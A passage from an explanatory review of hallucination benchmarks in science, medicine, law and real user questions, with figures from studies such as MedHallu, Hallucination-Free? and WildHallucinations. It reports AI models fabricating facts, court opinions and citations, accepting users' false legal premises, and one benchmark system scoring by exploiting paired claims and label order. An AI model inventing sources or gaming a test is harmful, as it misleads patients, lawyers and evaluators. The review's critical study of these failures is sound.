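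Correcting the swapped terms was even harder. Given the answer with the wrong term blanked out, GPT-4o restored the original term 28% of the time. This figure probably understates the model's ability, because only exact matches counted. A model that wrote "DNA" where the Reddit user had written "your DNA" would get no credit.

SciHallu's errors range from single words to whole paragraphs:

- **Words.** A paragraph about Prince Kornel, who took up a post in Java in 1788, moves the appointment to 1988 and renames him Raden Tumenggung Cactus.
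- **Sentences.** A list of problems that students have with translation now includes the impact of social media on language acquisition.
- **Paragraphs.** A description of how well a video game player knows Japanese becomes a description of her cooking skills.

Microsoft's Phi-4, the most accurate of the six models tested, flagged 82% of the paragraphs with altered words, 86% of those with altered sentences and 87% of those with a new topic. But no model correctly identified the level of the error in more than 2.4% of the paragraphs with altered words, and Phi-4 did so in only 0.3%.

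### False alarms and missing sources

A checker that flags almost everything can still have a high accuracy score. About 73% of SciHallu's paragraphs contain an inserted error, so a program that flagged every paragraph would be 73% accurate. Four of the six models scored lower. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model caught more than 90% of the errors at every level, but it also flagged 93% of the clean paragraphs. Mistral 7B flagged only 3% of the clean paragraphs but missed about three-quarters of those with altered words. Even Phi-4 flagged a quarter of the clean paragraphs.

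The same tendency appears with real papers. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three open models on the full text of articles from eight journals, asking whether each article contained "clear errors". All three answered yes for most articles, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for over 90% of the articles in six of the journals. The rate depended much more on the model than on the journal, which suggests that the answers had little to do with the articles and that a warning from such a checker is of almost no use to an author.

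Many of these checkers also lacked the material they needed. In SciHallu, the models saw the paper's title and abstract and the neighbouring paragraphs, but not the original paragraph. In ReFACT, they had no sources at all. A reader with only the text can reject an implausible name, such as a prince called Cactus, but can't tell whether the prince took up his post in 1788 or 1795. Both benchmarks therefore test background knowledge and judgement of plausibility more than the ability to compare a claim with evidence.

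When GPT-4o saw the original and the altered answer side by side, it picked the correct one only 60% of the time, compared with 67% accuracy on single answers. Gemma 3 12B did better when comparing answers, with its accuracy rising from 65% to 71%. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models may be unreliable judges of scientific facts. That is a fair warning about judges that rely on memory, but many benchmarks give the judge a reference answer or search results, which makes the job much easier.

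Newer models do far better when they have the evidence. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a system entered in a competition to judge whether supplied evidence supports a scientific claim. With GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 added, the system reached 96.2% on the development set, and it scored 98.2% in one category of the blind test. An audit attributed most of the remaining errors to the benchmark rather than the models. However, the system gained some of its score by using the fact that the test's claims come in pairs, which would not help someone checking a single claim. The team also found that the order of the released data revealed the labels, and corrected for it.

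### Nine languages

SHROOM-CAP is the best of these benchmarks for comparing languages, and its errors occurred naturally in model answers. Annotators with a background in language processing wrote 100 questions in each of nine languages about award-winning papers in their field. Small open models then answered the questions without seeing the full papers. For example, when Llama 3 8B was asked in English what taxonomy of outliers a particular paper uses, it gave a fluent answer that the annotator marked as factually wrong.

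Sinha and colleagues first ran six ready-made hallucination detectors on the data. The detectors' overall F1 scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.46, no better than guessing. One likely reason is the length of the papers. The researchers cut each paper into passages, had the detector compare the answer with each one, and kept the highest hallucination score. But most passages in a paper are unrelated to a given answer, so even a true answer will look unsupported when compared with some of them. When the detectors received only the relevant section, one detector's English score rose by 0.12, but another's fell slightly, so length is not the whole explanation.

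Systems built for the competition did much better. These are the best scores for factual mistakes:

| Language | Best F1 | Training data supplied |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.92 | Yes |
| Italian | 0.87 | Yes |
| French | 0.86 | Yes |
| Hindi | 0.84 | Yes |
| Spanish | 0.76 | Yes |
| Telugu | 0.72 | No |
| Bengali | 0.69 | No |
| Malayalam | 0.65 | No |
| Gujarati | 0.64 | No |

The winning English system used GPT-5-mini with retrieved text. A team that only prompted the open model GPT-OSS 20B, without outside material, scored 0.65 in English. The two systems used different models, so the gap can't be attributed to retrieval alone.

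The lower scores for Telugu, Bengali, Malayalam and Gujarati have several possible causes. Models have seen less text in these languages, but the teams also got no training examples in them and didn't know which languages would be tested until the test began. The questions and the models that answered them also differed between languages. One team made 1,514 of the 1,571 submissions, and with so many attempts at the same test, luck probably raised some of the best scores a little.

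Answers that give a quantity may most need checking. Sinha and colleagues found hallucinations in the answers to 92 of 121 questions that asked for a quantity, but only 14 of 40 that asked the model to confirm whether something was true. The number of times a paper had been cited made no significant difference. This may not contradict the earlier finding that models know less about obscure people, because all of these papers had won awards and a small model may not know the details of any of them.

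### Do inserted errors resemble the ones models make?

Researchers insert errors mainly for convenience. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which introduces another benchmark of this type, explains that natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model and expensive to label. Experts on SciHal needed an average of seven minutes per claim. An inserted error comes with its label and exact position.

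The drawback is that the errors reflect how they were made. In SciHallu, for example, GPT-4o-mini wrote five altered versions of each paragraph, and Hossain and colleagues kept the one with the lowest combined score for similarity to the original, similarity to the abstract, and perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is. This rule favours large distortions. It rejected a version that called the prince Raden Tumenggung Luriharta, which most readers would accept, and selected the one with "Cactus". Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that inserted errors lack the complexity and ambiguity of natural ones.

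Inserted errors may also differ in type from the problems users report. Before designing SciHal's labels, Li and colleagues looked at 136 pieces of user feedback. The most common complaint, at 35%, was that the answer missed the main concept. Factual errors and answers that were too general each made up 21%. A benchmark full of swapped names and reversed statements does not cover most of these complaints.

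Some alterations meant to introduce errors do not do so. The SciHal team left 35% of the claims unaltered, but the experts judged that the abstracts supported 39% of all claims. Even if every unaltered claim was supported, some altered ones must have been too. In ReFACT, human annotators rejected over 40% of a sample of the model's alterations because they were implausible, were not actually false or were badly marked, which shows why people need to check this type of benchmark.

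*Mycelium* (2026), a study of many detection benchmarks, warns that a detector that scores well on inserted errors may not do as well on natural ones. It also describes a compromise in which a model is asked a question without the text it needs to answer, so that it is likely to make something up. The errors are then the model's own, although the situation is artificial.

*HalluPeer* (2026) provides some direct evidence on whether detection skill carries over from artificial errors to real ones. It trained a detector on errors inserted into peer reviews of scientific papers, then ran it on 1,161 real reviews in which people had found 20 hallucinations. The detector caught all 20, but with a false alarm rate of 22.1%. If that rate applies per review, an editor would have to read about 250 false alarms to find the 20 real problems.

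*"AGI" team at SHROOM-CAP* (2025) describes a weaker detector, trained on a large mixture of existing datasets. It scored 0.60 in English, far below the winner's 0.92, and slightly below random guessing in Spanish. The mismatch between datasets is one possible cause, but the detector also had less evidence than the winner's, since the team lists adding the papers' abstracts as future work.

Mistakes by human authors are another source of natural errors. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) started with 6,018 papers that their authors had withdrawn because of critical errors. Many withdrawal notes did not describe the error, and only 1,225 cases were usable. *FLAWS* (2025) avoided this problem by having Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 insert 713 errors that undermine a paper's central claims. These errors are more relevant to science than a randomly changed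 name, but a model still generated them on request.

### Statements that no source can confirm yet

*Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces TruthHypo, a benchmark of 2,024 pairs of genes, chemicals and diseases. The model must say whether the two items in a pair are related and, if so, in which direction, for example whether a chemical and a gene's activity rise together or move in opposite directions. The correct relations come from papers published in 2024 or later, after the tested models' training data ended, so that the models have to form a hypothesis rather than recall a reported answer.

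GPT-4o did best. With help from earlier papers and a database of known relations, it reached an F1 of 0.90 for finding links between chemicals and genes, but it gave the fully correct answer for only 69% of the pairs. Xiong and colleagues conclude that models can often spot a link but get its direction wrong. The evidence that they can spot links is weak when they work from memory. Two-thirds of the chemical and gene pairs are linked, so a model that labelled every pair as linked would get an F1 of 0.80, and the four models scored between 0.80 and 0.83 without outside help. The "unrelated" labels are also uncertain, because they mean only that no link has been recorded, and someone may still discover one.

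The researchers then tested whether checking the reasoning behind a hypothesis helps predict if the hypothesis is true. Their checker, KnowHD, splits the reasoning into individual claims and looks for support for each in older papers and the database. GPT-4o-mini's hypotheses were correct for about 61% of the chemical and gene pairs, but for about 73% of the pairs where more than 80% of the claims had support. When GPT-4o-mini wrote five hypotheses for each pair and KnowHD picked the best supported one, accuracy across all three tasks rose from 59.9% to 63.4%.

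In a final test, two experts compared 54 pairs of free-form hypotheses. In each pair, one hypothesis was well supported and the other poorly supported. The experts judged the well-supported one more likely to be true 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Checking the reasoning can help a laboratory decide which ideas to test first, but it can't replace the experiment.

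## What do tests in medicine and law find?

Medicine and law have their own hallucination benchmarks, partly because people act on the answers, and a false one can harm a patient or lose a case. The two fields also need different checks, because a medical claim can usually be compared with research papers or a patient's record, while a legal answer has to be right for a particular court and date and cite a source that supports it.

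### Long answers to biomedical questions

*DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) adapted FActScore's claim-by-claim method to biomedicine. GPT-4 wrote exam questions from 2,519 articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. The researchers removed questions that make sense only alongside the article, such as those that mention "this study", and kept 8,573 in 29 categories, such as anaesthesia and surgery. GPT-4o split each model's answers into atomic claims, and a Perplexity model with access to web pages labelled each claim true or false. A model's DAHL score is the average share of true claims per answer.

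Scores ranged from 73.6% for the open model MPT 7B to 93.7% for GPT-4o, though GPT-4o's answers were about twice as long as those of the other models. Larger models did better, but the gains shrank as size increased. Qwen-2 rose from 76.1% with half a billion parameters to 88.7% with 7 billion, and a version about ten times larger scored only 1.3 points higher.

These results cover models from 2024 and earlier. The comparison favoured GPT-4o because Seo and colleagues deliberately ran the open models without the final training that teaches a model to follow instructions, which GPT-4o had received. The checker also performed poorly on claims that lose their meaning out of context, such as "This patient is not aware of the procedure." If it labelled even one claim "unknown", the whole answer was left out of the score.

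Two people graded 99 of the answers by hand, and their scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the automatic ones, so the automatic scores account for only about 30% of the variation in the human scores. This level of agreement may be enough to separate a strong model from a weak one, but not to decide whether a particular answer is safe to use.

### Spotting false medical answers

*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name for detecting hallucinations. It has 10,000 questions from PubMedQA, a collection of research questions with answers taken from biomedical papers. For each question, the open model Qwen2.5 14B read the correct answer and its source text, then wrote a false answer of about the same length. Three small models compared the two answers without the source text. The false answer normally entered the benchmark only if at least one of the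 three preferred it, and it counted as hard if all three did.

There are four types of false answer. The last column gives the share that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model detected.

| Type | Example from the paper | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Misread question | Asked whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis, the answer describes what vitamin C does in the body | 68.8% |
| Incomplete answer | Asked how penicillin treats strep throat, the answer is "Penicillin kills bacteria" | 54% |
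| Wrong mechanism | Aspirin reduces inflammation by blocking calcium channels in immune cells | 68% |
| Fabricated evidence | Knee surgery with "gold-infused synthetic grafts" had a 99.7% success rate | 76.6% |

Incomplete answers were the hardest to detect in MedHallu, just as missing information was one of the hardest errors for the SciHal experts to label consistently. But the examples of misread questions and incomplete answers contain no false statements, so a model could reasonably classify them as bad answers rather than hallucinations. Misread questions make up 76% of the benchmark and fabricated evidence only 0.5%, or about 50 answers, so MedHallu provides little evidence about how well models detect invented trials and statistics.

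Without the source text, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.74 overall and 0.63 on the hard answers. No other model scored above 0.62 overall. A program that called every answer false would score 0.67 if true and false answers were equally common, and only GPT-4o beat that. With the source text, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.88, and the average of the nine other general models rose from 0.53 to 0.78.

The four medically fine-tuned models gained less from the text than the general models did, going from 0.52 to 0.66 on average, and one of them, OpenBioLLM, got worse. A simple explanation is that the medical fine-tuning made some of them worse at using a text in the prompt. Pandit and colleagues suggest instead that these models already had the medical knowledge, but that seems unlikely, because without the text they did no better than the general models.

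The researchers also let the models answer "not sure". GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 0.74 to 0.80, but it gave a definite verdict on only 34% of the answers. OpenBioLLM gave a definite verdict on 99.7%, with an F1 score of 0.49. A hospital could reasonably use a checker that refers two-thirds of its cases to a person, but not one that gives a verdict on nearly every answer and is often wrong.

### Clinical notes and current models

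OpenAI's HealthBench, a well-known medical benchmark, measures more than hallucination, so its scores should not be read as hallucination rates. A judge model grades replies in health conversations against rubrics that physicians wrote, which cover completeness and clear communication as well as accuracy. A reply can lose points for leaving out a warning or failing to ask a necessary question, even if every statement in it is true.

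*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from machine-written notes of medical consultations. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of these significant, meaning that they could affect the patient's diagnosis or management. If the hallucinations were spread at random, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain one, and about one in eight would contain a significant one. The omission rate was higher, at 3.45%, and a doctor who reads only the finished note can't see what it omits.

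Other studies of clinical notes report much higher rates. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) cites one with a range of 15% to 35%, and argues that strict grading counts ordinary medical inference as hallucination. If a patient mentions taking metformin and the note lists diabetes, a strict definition treats this as a faithfulness error because the patient never mentioned diabetes. Most doctors would also infer diabetes, though they would occasionally be wrong because metformin has other uses. A grader who accepts every inference would miss those mistakes, but most clinicians would find the reported rate absurd if the grader accepted none.

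Several studies from 2026 tested newer models on clinical tasks:

- **Prescriptions.** *RxScribe Bench* (2026) had four models read prescriptions from Indian outpatient clinics. Most of the fabrications about medicines were wrong generic names. The sheet never shows the generic name, so the model has to infer it. Muse Spark 1.2 fabricated least and Claude Opus 5 most. Gemini 3.1 Pro invented fewer medication entries than GPT-5.6 but more entries overall, because it filled in more fields.
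- **Patients' questions.** *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* compared answers in English and Chinese about a disease of the hip. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest hallucination rate in both languages and Gemini 3.1 Pro had no hallucinations, but the differences between models were not statistically significant. Each model gave only 36 answers per language. A model with a true rate of 8% would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing none.
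- **Safety incidents.** *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* used models from 2024 and 2025 to find the causes of incidents in cancer radiotherapy. Hallucinations appeared in 11% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29% for Grok 3, 32% for GPT-4o and 61% for o3, a reasoning model.

These figures should not be ranked together, because reading a messy prescription, answering a patient and analysing an accident are different tasks, and the studies count different things. The prescription figures count invented entries on a form, while the other two give the share of responses that contain a hallucination.

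A single hallucination rate also doesn't show how dangerous the errors are. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, point out that a made-up reference and a made-up treatment protocol count the same in such a rate, although a clinician who believed them would do very different things. They gave five models 100 orthodontic questions and sorted the errors by severity. Forty-five of the questions named something that does not exist. Any details a model adds about such a thing must be invented, which avoids arguments over the answer key.

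### Court cases from memory

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic study in law, tested what models knew about American cases without looking them up. It used random cases from the federal district courts, the courts of appeals and the Supreme Court. The easiest questions asked whether a case existed. Harder ones asked what the court decided on the legal question (the *holding*) or how the case related to an earlier one.

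Hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. All four models are now obsolete, so the figures are of historical interest. As with the biographies in FActScore, the models did better on prominent cases and courts than on obscure ones, and most federal cases in a random sample are obscure.

Dahl and colleagues also found that the models often accepted false assumptions in questions and were poor at judging how certain they should be. This is worrying for people without a lawyer, who are more likely to start from a mistaken idea of the law and less likely to notice when an answer repeats it.

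### Commercial legal research tools

Legal publishers offered *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) as a remedy for hallucination. The tool searches a database of legal documents, and a language model writes an answer from the results. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such claims on LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They compared all three with GPT-4, which answered without any documents.

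The test has 202 questions, which the researchers registered publicly before running it so that they could not pick questions according to the results.

- **General research (80 questions)** covers legal doctrines, holdings and practice questions for the bar exam.
- **Questions tied to a place or time (70)** deal with overruled cases, new developments and points on which regional appeals courts disagree. One asks whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult.
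- **Factual recall (30)** includes questions such as who wrote a particular opinion.
- **False premises (22)** contain a mistake about the law. One involves the idea that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

Legal experts graded the answers by hand, first for correctness. If an answer was correct, they checked whether it was *grounded*, meaning that it cited valid authority for its main points.

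| Answer | Grade | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, without a citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucination |
| No such right exists | Incorrect | Hallucination |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Incomplete |

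Misgrounded answers matter as a category because the vendors defined "hallucination" more narrowly than the study did. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would have "hallucination-free" citations in LexisNexis's sense, since the case is real. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it offered a real case in which someone else wrote the opinion.

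All three tools hallucinated:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% |

GPT-4's rate was 43%, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), so the legal tools did better than a chatbot answering without looking up sources. But Ask Practical Law AI looks good in the last column mainly because it so rarely gave a full answer. Among complete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's contained a hallucination, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, which helps explain why it gave so few full answers.

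Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers tend to be more likely to contain at least one hallucination. Length probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because Westlaw's answers were 60% longer but its hallucination rate was about twice as high.

### What the legal tools got wrong

Many of the errors were misreadings of real cases. One Westlaw answer gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*. Another stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which a state court cannot do. Westlaw also presented a company's announcement about users' rights in the game *Second Life* as the court's own position. Lexis+ AI described a ruling as good law and cited the case that had overturned it.

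The tools list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could often work out the cause of a hallucination. The table shows the share of each tool's hallucinations to which each cause contributed, and some hallucinations had more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to find the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
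| Relied on authority that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoned wrongly from the sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's main weakness was its search. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term that sounds similar. Westlaw more often found suitable documents and then misread them, so it would have gained more from a better language model than from a better search engine.

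The tools rarely accepted a false premise, unlike the models that Dahl and colleagues had tested. But the grading made these questions somewhat easier, because a refusal counted as correct if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources.

Westlaw also sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software suppresses citations to cases that Westlaw flags as bad law but leaves the text in place. If so, this safety feature removes the citation when a lawyer most needs it to check the rule.

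A fourth person regraded 48 answers without seeing the first grades and agreed with 85% of them, which is good for such complicated material. The bigger limitation is that the researchers chose difficult questions on purpose, so the rates don't estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. The results still refute the claim that RAG has eliminated hallucinations. They are from spring 2024, and the products have changed since.

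Thomson Reuters refused three requests to test AI-Assisted Research and granted access only after the first results came out. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the test and said that it did not promise perfect answers, only that the citations its tool links to would be free of hallucinations. The company could keep that promise even if its tool misstated every case it linked to, so the promise is much narrower than many buyers would have understood.

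### A newer test of state law

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested both companies' newer products for comparing the laws of all 50 states. They asked 1,647 yes/no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from someone's unemployment benefits. The answer key came from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling.

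Westlaw's tool answered 58% of the questions correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions in the answer key, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. For example, it answered that Alaska could deduct the food stamp debts and cited unrelated sections of the law. Lexis+ AI's "yes" answers were right more often, 69% of the time, but it found only 29% of the provisions, so a lawyer who relied on it would have concluded that many existing laws did not exist.

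These scores measure accuracy, not hallucination as Magesh and colleagues define it, so they don't show whether the companies' products have improved since 2024. Some of the researchers had also helped to develop a competing research tool, STARA, which scored 83% on the same questions. When they checked STARA's apparent errors, they found that many reflected gaps in the government's own survey, and its score rose to 92%. They did not make the same correction for the commercial tools, whose scores may therefore be too low. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the background they gave the other tools.

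### Invented cases in court filings

Some of these errors reach the courts. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York in 2023. The lawyers had used ChatGPT for research, and their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court asked about these decisions, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

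Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the website Vaquill. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports 2,203 cases in a public tracker, 1,264 of them from 2026. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the people in the database had no lawyer.

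The numbers prove that invented cases are a problem in practice, but they can't be used to calculate a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI and the database includes only errors that a court noticed and wrote about. The count could rise even if models were improving, because more people now use AI for legal work, and judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for fake citations.

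Some evidence suggests that improvement has been uneven. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Specialist tools have also caused trouble in court. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted copying legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

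### How medical and legal errors differ

In medicine, the typical error is a wrong detail, such as a drug's generic name, a dose or a guideline recommendation, in an otherwise sensible answer. *Beyond Literal Summarization* mentions earlier work in which models often made up doses and guidelines.

In law, the typical error is in the authority cited. The case may not exist, the court may have held something else, or the ruling may come from the wrong jurisdiction. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that benchmarks should test whether the cited authority supports the claim for the relevant place, date, court and stage of the proceedings. A statement can be true in California but false in Texas, or true only until last year, and checking it against a general pool of web pages would miss these errors.

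Some errors are also easier to catch than others. Anyone with access to a case database can check in a minute whether a case exists. Checking whether a real case held the opposite of what the model claims means reading the opinion, and sometimes later opinions as well. A doctor can look up a dose quickly, but an invented symptom in a consultation note is harder to catch because the only evidence against it may be a recording or the doctor's memory of the conversation.

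## What do the questions that people really ask show?

The medical and legal benchmarks mostly use questions that researchers wrote or that a model derived from published papers. Chatbot users ask about a much wider range of subjects, such as a local driving school, an add-on for a video game or a benefit they might be entitled to. They also often misspell names or leave out context. Some benchmark makers therefore start from records of real conversations.

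Benchmarks built from real users' questions rarely use a random sample. Many requests, such as one to shorten an email, give a model little to get wrong, and checking hundreds of good answers to find a few hallucinations takes a lot of work. Keeping only the questions that seem likely to cause trouble takes less work but raises the measured rate. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, and a model hallucinates on 1% of the 900 easy ones and 40% of the 100 hard ones. It hallucinates on 49 questions overall, or 4.9%, but the rate on a benchmark of only the hard questions would be 40%.

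Selecting hard questions also distorts measurements of progress. If a new model makes half as many errors on the hard questions and the same number on the easy ones, its error rate on the benchmark falls by half, from 40% to 20%. For users, the rate falls by about two-fifths, from 4.9% to 2.9%.

### Two early benchmarks of filtered questions

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reported that 19.5% of ChatGPT's answers to "general user queries" contained hallucinations. The queries came from the training data of Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers trained to follow instructions. An OpenAI model had generated the 52,000 instructions in that data, so the queries only imitate what people ask.

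ChatGPT answered each instruction three times, and a program measured how similar in meaning the three answers were. The researchers kept the 5,000 instructions with the least similar answers, because a model's answers tend to vary more when it invents details. Three people then judged one answer to each instruction, and a majority marked 977 of the 5,000 answers as hallucinated. For example, when asked for the oldest photo of a cat, ChatGPT named "Cat with Blue Ribbon" and said that Antoine Claudet took it in 1840, which the labellers could not verify.

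The labellers agreed closely, so the count is fairly reliable, but it applies only to the filtered tenth of the instructions. If ChatGPT had made nothing up in response to the other 47,000, the rate for the whole set would have been 1.9%. The true rate is probably between that and the rate for the filtered tenth. The filter was also imprecise, because ChatGPT can give different responses to the same instruction without making a factual error, as when it writes three different poems about autumn.

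HaluEval also tested whether models could identify which of these answers contained hallucinations. The best accuracy was 80.4%, slightly below the 80.5% that a program would have scored by always answering that there was no hallucination.

Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024), in *HaluEval-Wild*, used questions that people really had asked. These came from ShareGPT, a collection of about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. The researchers filtered them in three steps:

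1. They trained a small model to recognise questions like those to which ChatGPT had replied with phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" or "As an AI language model". It picked out 8,067.
2. GPT-4 sorted these into five types, and two experts checked the sorting.
3. They put the questions to Alpaca and discarded any that it answered without hallucinating, until they had 100 questions of each type.

GPT-4 wrote a reference answer to each question using five passages from a web search, then judged the other models' answers against it. An answer passed if it agreed with the reference or if the model said it could not do what the user wanted. The table gives the share of answers that failed.

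| Type of question | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 Chat 70B | Alpaca 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope: future events, links, personal details | 14% | 26% | 61% | 64% | 99% |
| Complex reasoning: hard mathematics or programming | 33% | 60% | 69% | 83% | 100% |
| Inappropriate: illegal, offensive or biased content | 25% | 28% | 72% | 35% | 100% |
| Beyond text: images, sound or video | 9% | 41% | 45% | 71% | 99% |
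| Confused: nonsense, ambiguity or false statements | 12% | 22% | 40% | 49% | 98% |
| Average | 19% | 35% | 57% | 60% | 99% |

Alpaca's rate of 99% results from the third step, in which the researchers kept only questions that Alpaca had failed. The first step probably favours OpenAI's models, because the questions resemble ones that ChatGPT had declined, and declining counts as a pass.

The averages also mix several abilities. An error in a hard programming task is closer to the reasoning slips that Fan and colleagues leave out of their count, and a request for illegal content mainly tests whether a model refuses. The out-of-scope and confused questions come closest to testing hallucination in the usual sense, and GPT-4 Turbo failed on 14% and 12% of them, respectively. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that questions chosen to induce hallucinations may not represent everyday use. Three experts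 examined 20 of the reference answers and found a hallucination rate of 5%, compared with 20% for GPT-4's answers without the search.

### What models know about the things people mention

*WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) takes its subjects, but not its questions, from WildChat, a set of one million real conversations between users and chatbots. GPT-3.5 picked out the proper nouns in the users' English messages, and GPT-4o checked them and removed any with more than one meaning. The researchers then searched Google for each name, collected the text of up to ten pages, and dropped names without a usable page.

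This left about 7,900 *entities* (named people, places, products and other things), ranging from Nigeria and Crohn's disease to Jeyam Driving School and a beer called Lunatic Fridge IPA. For 52% of them, the collected pages did not include a Wikipedia article, so FActScore, which relies on Wikipedia for evidence, could not have tested them.

Fifteen models wrote a paragraph on what they knew about each entity. A program then checked the paragraphs claim by claim, as in FActScore, but against the collected pages. Zhao and colleagues calculated two scores:

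*WildFactScore* = supported claims ÷ all claims, averaged over the answers in which the model did not decline

*Strict score* = answers in which every claim is supported ÷ all entities

On the 5,891 entities that all of the top five models wrote about, GPT-4o had a WildFactScore of 95.1%, but only 39.7% of its paragraphs were free of unsupported claims. If its errors had been spread at random over answers of 27 claims, its average length, about 26% of the paragraphs would have had none. The errors therefore cluster to some extent in answers about entities on which the model is less reliable.

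The next table gives the WildFactScore for six of the models in the five largest domains.

| Model | People | Culture | Geography | Computing | Finance | All domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94.4% | 93.8% | 92.8% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 94.6% | 94.1% | 93.9% | 91.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.1% | 92.6% | 92.2% | 91.8% | 89.4% | 88.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.5% | 88.7% | 89.6% | 89.4% | 86.2% | 87.0% |
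| Sonar Large (with web search) | 78.4% | 88.4% | 87.6% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% | 86.0% | 81.6% | 75.1% |

People and finance were the hardest of the five domains. Only two of the 15 models scored above 90% on people and three on finance, compared with seven each on geography and computing. The weakest models scored by far the lowest on questions about people. Mistral 7B scored 27 points lower on people than on computing, whereas Claude 3 Haiku's scores for the five domains were within three points of each other.

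Claude 3 Haiku ranked first because of the questions it declined. It wrote about only 73% of the entities, compared with 95% for GPT-4o. On the entities that all of the top five models wrote about, it scored 93.7%, below GPT-4o's 95.1%. Declining hard questions changes which questions are scored, as a researcher's filter does, but it raises the score where the filter lowers it.

Zhao and colleagues also compared eight models' strict scores on entities with and without a Wikipedia page. All eight did worse on entities without a page, including Command R and Command R+, which have web search. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o dropped the most. Scores also fell for rarer names, which the researchers identified by the low probability a small language model gave them.

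The strict score used in these comparisons gives no credit for declining, so a model that sensibly says it has never heard of Lunatic Fridge IPA gets the same zero as one that invents a brewery for it. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o declined fewer than 5% of the entities, so refusals probably explain little of their drop. A more serious problem may be that the checker rejects more true claims about things without a Wikipedia page, because the web has less evidence about them.

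The checker rejected some true claims. The researchers reviewed the claims it had marked as unsupported for 50 entities and found that between 19% and 27% were not real mistakes, depending on the model. In one case, it rejected a statement that a camera's screen has 4.2 million dots, although a page it had retrieved gave the figure as 4,200,000. If GPT-4o's share in this sample applies to all its answers, its error rate falls from 7.7% of claims to about 6.2%. But the researchers did not review the claims the checker had accepted, so the true rate could also be higher.

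Another weakness is that some claims are almost impossible to get wrong, which lowers every model's error rate. One paragraph about the University of Cambridge, for example, produced 33 claims, two of which stated that it is a university.

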